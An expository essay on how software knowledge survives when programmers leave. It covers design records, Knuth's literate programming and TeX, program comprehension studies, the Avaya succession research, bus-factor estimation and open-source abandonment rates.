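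Researchers call such recorded reasons design rationale. Many teams now keep it in architecture decision records, short, dated notes stored with the code. Each note typically records one decision, the circumstances at the time, the alternatives and the expected consequences. When the team changes its mind, it normally adds a new note and marks the old one as superseded. The old note is still an accurate record of the earlier decision, but a reader who misses the newer one will be misled.

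Records go stale largely because nothing breaks when they do. Parnas and Clements observe that programmers often write a fact down wherever they thought of it and repeat it elsewhere, so whoever changes the program cannot find every passage that needs correcting. They want each fact recorded in only one place. Even then, people who know that a document is wrong have little incentive to correct it, because they seldom need to read it, and the people who do need it can't tell that it is wrong.

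There is little evidence that such records are worth the effort. Parnas and Clements cite a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and programmers used it to work out what a change could and could not touch. This shows that a careful document can stay useful for a long time, but the A-7E work was a single demonstration project, and nobody compared its maintainers with a similar group who had no such document.

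### Literate programming

Knuth's *Literate Programming* introduced WEB, a system in which the programmer writes an essay with the code embedded in it. Tools then turn the essay file into both a readable document and a program that a computer can run. In a 1992 book with the same title, Knuth describes the aim as treating a program as literature addressed to human beings, and says that this makes programs more robust and easier to maintain.

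In literate programming, the essay that explains a program can present the code in whatever order is easiest to follow. Cook (2016), in *Literate programming*, describes overlooking this at first when handing over a complicated algorithm to a client. A few lines of the code needed several paragraphs of explanation, and Cook had meant to explain them in the order of the source code.

Knuth used the method for TeX, his typesetting program, and left an unusually full record of it. *The Errors of TeX* (1989) lists 865 errors and improvements from about ten years of work. Some concern how TeX divides a paragraph into lines. TeX gives each line a number of "demerits" and chooses the breaks with the lowest total. The badness *b* of a line measures how loose or tight its spacing is, and the penalty *p* discourages breaks in awkward places, such as at a hyphen. For penalties of zero or more, the first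 formula for demerits was (b + p)², which Knuth soon changed to (1 + b + p)².

A reader can work out from the code what the 1 does. It gives even a perfect line one demerit, so a paragraph with more lines gets more demerits. Knuth's paper confirms that he added the 1 to encourage shorter paragraphs.

He later changed the formula again, to (1 + b)² + p². Under the old formula, a line with b = 50 and p = 100 followed by a perfect line gets 151² + 1² = 22,802 demerits. Another pair of lines, one with b = 0 and p = 100 and the other with b = 100 and p = 0, gets 101² + 101² = 20,402, so TeX chose that pair even though it looked much worse. The new formula gives 12,602 and 20,202, so TeX now chooses the first pair. A successor who had only the final formula could hardly guess the reason for the change, and might restore the old one, thinking it neater.

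Elsewhere in the program Knuth found the right sequence of logical tests only with great difficulty, and he left a comment asking readers to "think thrice before daring to make any changes here". A successor can tell from the comment that changing the tests safely requires some further knowledge, but not what that knowledge is.

TeX is good evidence that an author can write down far more than most do, but not that doing so is affordable, since few employers would pay for a ten-year log. Knuth admits that keeping the log didn't help him make fewer mistakes, though a successor might value it for other reasons.

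Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, revives the idea for people who work with coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps. Burke's language, notlob, keeps the explanation, code and tests in a single file for both people and agents. Its tools build a map that links names in the prose to the code and tests, and report missing imports and unused references as errors.

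This deals with only one kind of staleness. One of Burke's examples is a program that converts numbers into Roman numerals, with text explaining that it repeatedly takes the largest symbol that fits. If somebody switched to another method that produced the same numerals, every test would still pass, but the explanation would be false. Burke suggests giving the map to language models so they can look for such contradictions, but leaves experimental evaluation to future work.

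### Code as the main home of the theory

*Knowledge as Code* goes further and says of Naur's view, "We claim the opposite." The paper is about knowledge that is written in a programming language or machine-readable data format and that a computer can check by executing it. It compares code with speech, writing and the weights of language models on thirteen properties, such as whether people can copy the knowledge without loss and whether a machine can test it. Code has all thirteen, writing seven, the weights three and speech one.

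Part of code's score here comes from counting comments as code. *Knowledge as Code* concedes that a computer can't execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice, and that these belong in comments, which are no easier to check than other prose. Naur thought that a programmer with the theory could justify every part of the program, and *Knowledge as Code* relies on ordinary writing for those justifications.

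Its own illustration shows both the strength of the idea and this gap. A short script calculates the dose of radiation that a hospital machine delivers. One constant comes from a physics table and another from a measurement of that machine. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. If the machine's output drifts, the next run of the test will expose the outdated constant, which a comment could not do. But the listing doesn't include a reason for choosing 2%. Deciding how much error is acceptable takes the sort of judgement that Collins's baker makes about bread.

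A test can also preserve an author's mistake. Knuth had a severe test program for TeX, and twice discovered that he had approved the wrong output and that TeX had never handled the test correctly.

The paper's measurements come from 29,260 sessions that one developer ran with coding agents between February and October 2026. Of 400 sampled commands and small programs that the agents had run to find something out, 109 could still give an informative answer, and for 78 of those (71.6%) the original answer still held. Older answers were no less reliable than recent ones, because specific events, such as software upgrades, made answers wrong. Agents alone had written 41 of the developer's projects. Five had tests that ran, and all of those passed, but 33 had no tests. These results are encouraging for facts such as how an installed tool behaves, but they don't measure how long the reasons for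 a design stay true or whether a successor could find them.

The paper's direct argument against Naur is that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory must exist outside their minds, mainly in the code. Burke starts from the same fact but notes that, on Naur's view, the human programmer must then hold the theory. The fact alone is not enough to establish which position is right, because an agent might be changing a program without any adequate theory of it.

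The disagreement is also partly about what "knowledge" means. *Knowledge as Code* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating knowledge as claims and arguments that can exist in a library even if nobody knows them, whereas Naur treats it as an ability. The code could contain most of the claims and still leave its reader unable to extend the program.

### One number in a training script

Suppose an AI company's training script contains the number 0.7. At each step the script computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that determines how to adjust the model. An occasional bad batch of text produces a gradient so large that the adjustment would damage the model, so the script caps the gradient's length at 0.7. If the length ‖g‖ is greater than 0.7, the script multiplies the gradient by 0.7/‖g‖. A gradient of length 3.5, for example, shrinks to a fifth of its size. A successor wants to double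 the batch size, the amount of text the model processes at each step, and needs to know whether 0.7 will still be right.

The successor can learn from the code exactly what the cap does and where it applies, and perhaps from the change history that it used to be 1.0. They can also train small models with different caps and see what happens. This takes computing time, and the best value for a small model may not suit a large one, but it could teach them something the original team never knew.

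A comment might read "lowered from 1.0 after training became unstable". The successor then knows what the cap is for and will not raise it casually, but still doesn't know whether the instability had anything to do with the batch size.

A decision record could list the values the team tried and what happened with each, for example that training broke down twice at 1.0 and was noticeably slower at 0.5. It could also give the batch size at the time and include a note to retest the cap if the batch size changed. This is nearly everything the successor needs, provided it is still true.

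The author might remember more. She suspected a set of corrupted files, which a colleague removed a month later, and she never went back to 1.0 because the next training run was due. She would try 1.0 first if she were in the successor's place. She could have written all of this down, but it didn't seem worth recording at the time. She can also answer questions that nobody had thought of then, such as whether the cap will matter on a new type of chip.

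Or she might say that she copied 0.7 from another team's script and never wondered about it. Then her absence makes no difference, and the successor will have to run the experiment.

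## How do programmers learn code they did not write, and how long does it take?

A successor who can't ask the author about the 0.7 in the training script can still read the code around it, run the script, and change the value to see what happens. Programmers learn other people's code this way all the time, usually with a knowledgeable colleague nearby. Naur thought newcomers needed that colleague. Researchers have studied how programmers come to understand a program, where they get stuck, and how much they get done after taking over from someone else.

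### Reading from the purpose down and from the code up

In the early 1980s the psychologist Ruven Brooks wrote that a person reading a program starts with a guess. Someone who knows payroll opens a payroll program expecting to find gross pay, deductions and net pay. They break this expectation into smaller ones, such as a table of tax brackets for each province. To test a guess, the reader looks for what Brooks called beacons, features that typically indicate what a piece of code is for. A list of province codes next to rising percentages is a good beacon for a tax table. Researchers call this top-down comprehension, because the reader starts from the program's purpose and works towards the individual lines.

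Nancy Pennington, who studied professional programmers a few years later, found that they often worked from the bottom up. They figured out which statements run in which order, grouped these into larger steps, and only later connected the steps with anything outside the computer. Suppose a good programmer who knows nothing about payroll finds a pension contribution multiplied by 4.95/5.95. They can follow the result through the program and see that it reduces the income tax, but still have no idea why the fraction is there.

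Top-down readers tend to see what they expect. Someone who has only worked with cumulative payroll formulas may assume the program uses one too and enter the wrong rate. Bottom-up readers make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody can trace every line of a large program.

Anneliese von Mayrhauser, who studied the maintenance of large programs, concluded that programmers switch as needed between guessing what the code does and tracing it line by line. A beacon found while tracing may prompt a new guess, and when a guess fails, the reader goes back to tracing. She also pointed out that much of the evidence for earlier models came from small programs, and that most of those models assumed a reader who wants to understand the whole program. A programmer fixing a particular fault usually wants to understand as little of the program as possible.

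This matters for Naur's argument because top-down reading relies largely on knowledge of the field rather than of the program. A company that has lost its payroll team can hire an accountant, but no one it can hire will know why the team chose one sensible design over another.

### How much of the working day goes into comprehension

Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded what 78 professional developers on seven projects did at their computers, for a total of 3,148 working hours. They logged activity in web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools, because developers use all three to learn about code. They sorted the time into navigation, editing, comprehension and everything else. Developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, and senior developers spent a smaller share on it than junior ones.

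Developers at Microsoft gave a different impression when LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, asked how they had divided their time over the past week. The 104 software engineers whose answers counted reported spending most of it on things other than understanding or editing existing code. But the survey counted designing, testing and communicating separately, and developers can learn code while doing these, for example by asking a colleague about a function. People also remember their weeks badly. The logs are limited too, since they can record that a file is open but not what the developer is thinking about.

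Neither group consisted mainly of people who had just inherited a program. The Microsoft developers had spent an average of 2.6 years on their current codebase. Programmers therefore keep spending time on understanding a program even while the team that knows it still maintains it, and a new team needs additional time to learn it in the first place.

### The hardest questions

LaToza and colleagues also gave the developers a list of 19 possible problems. The most common serious problem, reported by 66%, was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code. Understanding code that someone else wrote was a serious problem for 56%, and understanding their own old code for only 17%. The gap between the last two figures gives some indication of how much it helps to have written the code. It may exaggerate the benefit a little, because people could be reluctant to admit that they no longer understand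 their own work.

More specific questions clarified what "rationale" covers. Of the developers surveyed, 82% said it took a lot of effort to find out why the code was implemented as it was, and 73% said the same about finding out whether it had been a temporary workaround. Smaller majorities also had trouble with how the code worked (69%) and what it was meant to do (62%).

For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers (2010) asked 179 Microsoft developers to describe, in their own words, hard questions they had recently asked about code. The answers contained 94 distinct questions, which the researchers sorted into 21 categories. Questions about rationale came up most often, with 42 reports. Fifteen developers wanted to know why the code wasn't written some other way, 14 why it was written this way, and nine whether something was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". Four asked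 how it had ever worked. These numbers show how many developers mentioned a question, not how often it arises, and they all come from one company.

Programmers also struggle with questions that don't depend on knowing why the code was written as it was. For example, they may want to know whether the income tax amount can still change after the payroll program calculates it. To find out, they have to search all the paths the program might take. LaToza and Myers report in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions* that half the bugs 13 developers introduced in a laboratory study were associated with questions of this type. In a survey of 460 professionals, developers asked questions of this general kind more than nine times a day, and 82% found at least one of them somewhat hard to answer.

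The author might answer such a question faster than a stranger, but the answer is in the code, so a patient reader or a better tool can find it after the author has gone. Inherited code is therefore expensive partly because finding these answers takes labour, which a company can pay for. But the reason for rejecting another design may not be in the files, however much the company spends on searching them.

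### Down the hall

When the Microsoft developers needed to understand some code, they looked at the code first. Of the time they spent on understanding, an average of 42% went to reading the source, 20% to running it in a debugger, and 16% to studying past changes and the comments on them. When this didn't help, they walked over to a colleague's office and seldom turned to the design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. Developers reported an average of 8.4 unplanned face-to-face meetings a week with teammates and 2.6 with people outside the team, though the numbers varied enormously from person to person.

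One developer told LaToza and colleagues how he had investigated an error on a web page. He reproduced the error, found that the program was trying to use a value that didn't exist, and traced the value back through one object after another. The third object had locks around it, which stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once. By then he was in code he neither owned nor understood. He knew a colleague was working on it, so he asked the colleague why it was designed that way. He then made a change, realised it wouldn't work, and went back to ask again.

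The developer had made a lot of progress with the code and the debugger alone. He needed his colleague only where a change could break an arrangement he couldn't see, and he went to him twice. A written explanation of the locks might have made the first visit unnecessary, but the question he brought to the second came up only because his attempt had failed.

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each and noted 21 types of information that they looked for. The searches that developers most often had to put off were about the design and behaviour of programs, such as why somebody had written the code in a particular way or what the program was supposed to do. Developers often postponed the work itself because the only person who knew the answer was unavailable. They may have been able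 to find the answer themselves, but may have chosen to wait because asking a colleague would take less time than studying the source code.

LaToza and colleagues report that developers rarely wrote down what they had learned in these conversations, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment meant checking the file out of version control, editing it and checking it back in, perhaps with a review. Some developers also feared that a comment under their name would make them the official expert on code they barely knew.

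Almost every team relied instead on a "team historian", often the lead developer, who had usually been with the code longest. Newcomers commonly got a mentor, often the historian. The team gave them selected bugs to fix, because fixing a bug seemed to require less knowledge of the design than building a feature, and colleagues reviewed their early changes with extra care. This closely resembles the apprenticeship Naur recommended, and Microsoft's teams seem to have adopted it for practical reasons.

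Programmers outside Microsoft have the same habit. It Will Never Work in Theory's *On the Comprehension of Program Comprehension* (2015) summarises a study of industrial programmers by Maalej, Tiarks, Roehm and Koschke, which also found that developers preferred to get knowledge face to face. None of the developers observed used the special tools that researchers had built for understanding programs, and they seemed not to know that such tools existed.

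### Finding the mentors at Avaya

To measure the effects of a handover, a researcher must know who took over from whom, and companies rarely keep a list. Audris Mockus, a researcher at the telecommunications company Avaya, reconstructed the handovers from the change history of the company's software. He was mainly interested in offshoring, the transfer of work to a site in another country.

In *Transfer of Code Ownership, Implicit Teams, and Organizational Tomography*, Mockus calls the developer who takes over code a follower and the developer who hands it over a mentor. When two developers changed the same set of files at different times, the later one may have succeeded the earlier one. Mockus scored every possible mentor for each follower and picked the one with the highest score.

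The simplest score for a candidate mentor counts the files they changed before the follower did. The score that worked best weights each of these files by the share of all its changes that the two people made between them. Suppose Ben changed two files before Anna did, and together they made 90% of the changes to one and 80% of the changes to the other. Ben scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Carl changed three files before Anna, but everybody edits these files, and he and Anna made only 10% of the changes to each, so he scores 0.3. Carl would be the mentor by the simple count, but Ben has the higher weighted score and is more likely to have handed his work to Anna.

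Mockus tested the scores on ten offshoring transfers for which interviews had identified the real mentor. Each follower had between 127 and 177 candidate mentors. The weighted score ranked the real mentor first for two followers and in the top ten for seven. For the other three, the real mentor ranked 20th, 21st and 24th. These results are far better than chance, but they also mean that many pairs in the larger analysis probably match a follower with the wrong person.

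### What the followers got done

Mockus measured productivity as the number of deltas (single recorded changes to the code) a developer made per month. The productivity ratio is the follower's figure divided by the mentor's, so a ratio of 0.41 means the follower made 41 changes for every 100 the mentor made. The averages below are geometric means from the 2008 version of the work, which uses letters for Avaya's sites.

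| Mentor's site | Follower's site | Productivity ratio | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.41 | 76 |
| B | B | 0.43 | 32 |
| C | C | 0.24 | 32 |
| A | B | 0.29 | 17 |
| A | C | 0.19 | 6 |
| C | B | 0.11 | 22 |

Followers made fewer than half as many changes as their mentors even when both worked at the same site, and fewer still when they worked at different sites. Among followers of mentors at site A, the ratio of the follower's changes to the mentor's was about 30% lower for those at site B, and about 54% lower for the six at site C, than for those at A. Moving work from mentors at C to followers at B also cut the ratio by about 54%. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because followers who took over within C did worse than followers at B who took over from mentors at A.

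Mockus (2009), in *Succession*, extended the analysis to 1,012 pairs and estimated the effects of several factors together. Offshoring reduced the ratio to an estimated 0.53 of that for a comparable transfer without offshoring (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.67), which agrees fairly well with the comparisons between sites. Product size had an even larger effect. The ratio in the largest products was about 0.30 of that in the smallest, and in medium-sized products it was about 0.63. These effects multiply, so the predicted ratio for a large product sent offshore is about a sixth of that for a small product that stays at home (0.53 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16).

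The ratio also fell roughly with the square root of the mentor's number of followers, so each of four followers had about half the ratio of a sole follower. It roughly halved again when the code was not the mentor's main work. Naur would have expected this, since someone who only partly understands a program can't teach the rest. Mockus also found no sign that transfers went better over the years, despite expecting them to as Avaya gained experience with offshoring.

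He concluded that managers need two people to replace one after an offshore transfer, and three to replace one on the largest products. Staffing a project on these numbers would be risky, because a count of changes is a poor measure of work. Replacing 5.06 with 6.14 counts as one change, and so does an edit to the same file that took a week of thought. The mentor may also have made most changes while the product was new and there was plenty to write, while the follower inherited it when customers wanted only repairs. If companies prefer to send such mature products offshore, followers will make fewer changes relative to their mentors even if they understand the code perfectly.

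The scoring rule probably adds its own bias. It favours candidates who made a large share of the changes to a file, so it tends to pick prolific mentors, and almost anyone looks slow next to the most prolific person on a team. This makes it hard to interpret the 0.41 and 0.43 as measures of the loss caused by succession. The comparison between local and offshore followers is more reliable, because the same bias presumably affects both.

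### From small repairs to central work

Minghui Zhou and Mockus found in *Developer Fluency* (2010) that the number of tasks developers completed per month rose with their time on a project, then levelled off. The rise lasted a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, and up to 12 months in a large one.

These counts understate how long newcomers take to learn a large program. The counts stopped rising within a year, but developers were still taking on harder tasks after that. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept increasing throughout the three years they measured.

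They also rated how central each task was to the project, based on its importance to customers, its effect on the rest of the system, the contact with other people it required and its consequences for future work. Centrality rose in a nearly straight line over the three years, so developers needed at least that long to reach the most central tasks, and we can't tell from the study when the rise ends. Researchers who later relied on the paper treated five years in the industry as the point when managers trust developers with mentoring and work critical to customers.

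At the payroll company, a new programmer might be closing as many requests as anyone else by the first winter, most of them for corrected rates and rearranged reports. Someone who had been there for years would still decide how the program should handle staff abroad. A programmer can thus be able to modify a program years before being able to extend it.

Some of that delay has causes other than learning the code. Managers assign the tasks, and a cautious one may keep important work from a newcomer who could do it well. Developers who struggle are also more likely to leave, so those who remain after three years may have been better developers from the start.

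### A team with nobody to ask

The successors in these studies generally had colleagues who knew the code, or at least worked for a company that employed such people. Mockus notes that a follower and a mentor may never have communicated, so not all of his pairs are apprenticeships. But an Avaya developer with a difficult question could normally find someone to ask.

A team without mentors or experienced colleagues has nobody to answer its questions, pick out safe first tasks, or tell it which half of the program to ignore. It also has nobody who knows the design to review its early changes, which may be the most serious loss, given how much group B needed group A's review.

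It is hard to estimate how much slower such a team would be. Rigby, Zhu, Donadelli and Mockus, in an abstract reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), cite earlier research showing that people who maintain abandoned code get less done and are more likely to make mistakes. In the Avaya figures, followers also did worse when the mentor was far away or had many others to help. But offshoring brings different working hours and often a different language, so the halved ratio doesn't measure the value of a mentor alone, and extending the trend to a team with no mentor at all would be guesswork.

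Developers can also learn some of what they need to know about a program without help from the people who wrote it. They ask colleagues because it is quick, and those who can't ask will read more, run more experiments and put up with worse documents. LaToza, Garlan and colleagues, in *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, gave 13 developers three hours to study the design of an unfamiliar open-source program of 54,000 lines. The three with the most expertise explained the underlying cause of a design problem and changed the code to remove it, while the novices dealt only with the symptoms. Three people and one program are not much evidence, but these experts had no help from the original team. General skill evidently supplies some of what Naur expected newcomers to get from that team.

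The team also becomes less isolated with time, because once one member has worked out what the locks around an object are for, the others can ask that person. For a capable team that starts with only the files, reasonable minimum estimates for reaching a steady pace of routine changes are a few months on a small program and a year on a large one. These are minimums because they come from developers who had help. By then the team will have its own historian, who can explain every change the team has made but may still be guessing at the reasons for the code it inherited.

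## What happens to software when the people who know it leave?

A team that relies on one person to know the history of its code is in trouble when that person leaves. In 1994, when Python was still a young programming language, a member of its mailing list asked what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. The member had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on one man.

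Programmers now measure this risk by a project's bus factor, or truck factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble, whether they are hit by a bus or take another job. In 1994, for example, Python had a bus factor of one.

### Computing the bus factor

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) uses a project's change history to estimate how many developers would have to leave before the project got into trouble. The method identifies who could maintain each file, then counts how many of these people would have to leave before more than half the files had nobody who could maintain them.

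For the first step they borrow a score called the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file raises the developer's score almost as much as making seven later changes. Each change by someone else lowers the score, but by less than the one before.

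Avelino and colleagues then divide each developer's score by the highest score for that file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. A file can have more than one author.

Suppose four developers maintain a payroll program of ten files. Dina created the file for the payslip layout and has changed it ten times, and Erik has changed it nine times. Dina's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 ln 10 ≈ 5.29. Erik's is 3.293 + 0.164 × 9 − 0.321 ln 11 ≈ 4.00, which is about 0.76 of Dina's, so both are authors. The same calculation for the other nine files might give this result:

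| File | Authors |
|---|---|
| Tax tables | Dina |
| Tax calculation | Dina |
| Tax credits | Dina |
| Pension contributions | Dina |
| Pay periods | Dina |
| Payslip layout | Dina, Erik |
| Bank transfers | Erik |
| Employee records | Erik, Farah |
| Year-end forms | Farah |
| Login screen | Gus |

The algorithm removes whoever is an author of the most files, checks how many files have no author left, and repeats.

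1. Dina goes first, with six files. Five files now have no author, because Erik can still look after the payslip layout. Five is exactly half, so the algorithm continues.
2. Erik goes next, with three files. The payslip layout and the bank transfers lose their last author, while the employee records still have Farah. Seven of the ten files now have no author, so the algorithm stops.

The bus factor is two. If Erik had changed the payslip layout eight times instead of nine, his score would have been only 0.72 of Dina's, and Dina would have been the file's only author. Her departure alone would then have left six files without an author, and the bus factor would have been one.

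The company should worry about Dina in either case, since nobody else knows how the program calculates tax. The algorithm treats the tax calculation and the login screen as equally important, and some of the developers Avelino and colleagues consulted objected to this. The choice of files can also change the result greatly. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and a bus factor of two when they excluded them.

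Removing the person with the most files first is also only a shortcut. If all of that person's files have other authors too, the departure leaves no file without an author, and losing somebody with fewer files may matter more. *Fast and Accurate Heuristics for Bus-Factor Estimation* (2025) criticises this order of removal and proposes alternatives.

Of the 133 popular open-source projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, 65% had a bus factor of one or two. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel without its drivers. The researchers asked each project's developers whether losing the people counted in its bus factor would cause trouble. Developers from 57 projects gave a clear answer. In 30 projects they agreed at least partly, and in 27 they disagreed. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over.

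### How often somebody else took over

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens by calculating the bus factor year by year for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The developers counted in the bus factor are a project's core developers, and 57% of the projects had only one. In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left at some point, most often in the first two years.

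An abandoned project counted as surviving if at least one new person later became a core developer under the same formula. In Satis, for example, the two core developers made their last changes in August and December 2015, and by January 2017 a third person had qualified. Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived. In 86% of these, a single new core developer kept the project going, usually within a year.

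The other 187 projects still received changes from minor contributors after their core developers left, but none of these contributors took over. The typical project in this group received another 126 changes, compared with 505 for the typical survivor.

In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had already contributed before the old ones left. In 41% they were all newcomers, and the remaining 7% had some of each. The researchers wrote to the new core developers, and 33 replied. Seventeen had stepped in because they used the program themselves, often at work. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them, so some of these "abandoned" projects still had people who could answer questions.

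The most common obstacle was lack of time, which seven people mentioned. Five had struggled to get permission to change the main copy of the code, typically because its owners had disappeared. Four found it hard to keep new versions compatible with old ones, three lacked experience, and four had met no obstacles. Nobody listed difficulty in understanding the code as a separate obstacle, but the researchers could only email people who had succeeded, so they would have missed anyone who struggled with the code and gave up.

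The survival rate is probably too high as well. The study counts a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a project's only developer quits and nobody touches the code again, the most recent change is that developer's own, so the rule, taken literally, counts them as still present. The study also left out projects openly labelled as unmaintained. Both choices remove some abandoned projects from the sample.

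### Is the danger a myth?

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on a much larger scale, using 36,464 GitHub projects with at least ten contributors, two years of history and 20 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. The paper's full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities.

The results don't support the title. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those (8,849 out of 32,689) attracted a new one. The frequency of these losses doesn't show that they aren't a crisis, because a common event can still do harm, and Nourry and colleagues didn't measure harm. They themselves call the first year critical, because that is when projects are most likely to lose their core developers.

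One study found that 90% of projects lost their core developers and the other found 16%, partly because the 2024 sample includes many small projects, which may have begun as one person's hobby. The two studies also define departure differently. Nourry and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without changes, apparently even if nobody else was still working on the project. The count therefore includes projects where all work had stopped, which raises the abandonment rate and lowers the survival rate.

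The 41% figure is more relevant to someone who depends on a well-known program, though it is somewhat optimistic, and 27% is a better guide for an ordinary project. The survivors were younger than the other abandoned projects in the 2019 study but older in the 2024 study. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had time to gather users who might step in, while the 2019 study suggests that some older projects may simply be finished.

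That last possibility is a problem for both survival rates. Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, point out that an abandoned project may have reached the end of its useful life, in which case nobody has lost anything. The 2019 researchers read the introductory pages of their 187 non-survivors and found only one program described as complete. But people who abandon a program for something better don't always update its introductory page.

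### Abandoned files

A large project usually loses a few people every month rather than everyone at once, and their knowledge of particular files goes with them. Rigby and his co-authors measured this loss for the Chrome browser and a project at Avaya. They attributed each line of code to the last person who had changed it, and counted a file as abandoned when at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left.

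Rigby and colleagues found that the Avaya project lost an average of 209 files per quarter in this way. In the worst 5% of quarters, the expected loss was 797 files, nearly four times the average, so a manager who plans for an average quarter will sometimes be badly short of people.

Experienced colleagues picked up most of the abandoned files. According to It Will Never Work in Theory, 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54% of those at Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter adopted only 16% of Chrome's abandoned files. This fits Mockus's finding that developers reach central tasks only after years on a project. Each departure therefore adds to the work of the people whose loss would hurt the project most.

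Rigby and colleagues also concluded that simple bus-factor estimates exaggerate the danger. When they simulated departures by picking developers at random, the losses were larger than those from actual departures. Nassif and Robillard found the same in most of the eight open-source projects they studied in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, and suggest that the biggest contributors are less likely to leave.

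In seven of those eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. Whether this matters depends on the file. If the code for British Columbia's tax rates has no author left, somebody will have to study it within months, but a routine that rounds amounts to the nearest cent could go ten years without an author and nobody would notice.

### Do departures cause defects?

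If a departing developer takes knowledge that others need, the remaining developers should make more mistakes. Mockus tested this on a large project at Avaya. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reports that customers were more likely to find defects in code after people had recently left the organisation. An influx of newcomers had no such effect, perhaps because they started on simple tasks. Code complexity mattered more than either, but Mockus's measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults.

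Foucault, Palyart and colleagues found the opposite in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*. They divided five well-known projects (Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, jQuery and Rails) into modules and measured how much code newcomers, leavers and long-standing developers had changed in each. They also counted the bug fixes each module needed after a release, relative to its size. Modules where newcomers had changed more code needed more fixes, clearly so in three of the five projects. In none of the projects did they find a relation between bug fixes and how much code the leavers had changed.

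This doesn't show that newcomers wrote the bugs. In four of the five projects, modules where long-standing developers had been busy also needed more fixes. Perhaps code that people change a lot has more bugs, whoever changes it. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these effects statistically, but their models didn't give usable results.

A third study makes the evidence less clear. In *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) repeated Mockus's analysis on Chrome. After controlling for the number of people who shared each piece of code, they were surprised to find that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

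Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing when Mockus studied it, while Chrome was growing fast. Layoffs remove knowledge, but they also leave the remaining people with more work, and those people may be looking for other jobs. In a growing team, someone who leaves probably has a colleague ready to take over. These studies therefore don't establish that departures in general increase defects. The Avaya result may well hold for a shrinking team, which is closer to the situation Naur had in mind.

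### Reviewers, users and fading memories

All these measures credit people with knowledge if they changed the code. Jabrayilzade and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who writes very little code but reviews everybody else's changes and joins every design discussion. This person may understand the program better than anyone, yet an authorship count gives them almost no credit. Jabrayilzade and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which a third of the projects had key people whose contributions were largely invisible in the change history. When they asked 269 engineers how knowledge spreads in a team, code reviews ranked second, after commits (recorded changes to the code).

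They built a version of the calculation that includes reviews and meetings, and tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Its estimates were off by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for the original algorithm. The improvement is small, partly because the projects had recorded few reviews. Both errors are large for a number that is usually one or two, though most of the error may come from the biggest projects, where the engineers disagreed about the right answer.

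Authorship counts don't include users. A clerk who has used a payroll program for ten years knows which deductions it gets wrong and what the finance department expects of it. Such knowledge is part of what Naur meant by relating a program to the world. The rescuers in the 2019 study who stepped in because they used the software presumably had some of this knowledge before their first change.

On the other hand, the counts don't adjust for what authors may have forgotten. A developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues that with old code, "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes". In the JetBrains survey, 76% of the engineers agreed that knowledge of code fades, and their median estimate was that people lose half of what they know about a file in four months. At that rate, Dina would have less than 2% of her knowledge of the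 tax tables left after two years. That seems far too little, given how few of the Microsoft developers in LaToza's survey had serious trouble understanding their own old code. The engineers' estimates also varied widely. Still, a team may have lost part of a program's theory even if none of the program's authors have left.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) explores a newer complication, which is that developers who commit AI-generated code under their own names get credit for knowing it even if they haven't read it closely.

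### Does a 41% survival rate refute Naur?

Naur held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that organisations should try to revive a dead program only in exceptional situations. However, 128 projects continued after losing all their core developers.

In about half of these, however, the program may never have died in Naur's sense. The new core developers had already contributed while the old ones were there, and may have learned from them in the way he recommended. The 41% of survivors that only newcomers rescued count most against him. That is about 52 projects, or one in six of the 315 that lost their core developers. Even there, the newcomers may have used the program for years, and they could read old public discussions or write to former developers. One project in the 2016 survey, an extension of Homebrew, was doing well after its main author left. A developer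 there credited both its comprehensive documentation and people ready to teach newcomers the rules, so the case supports Knuth about as well as it supports Naur.

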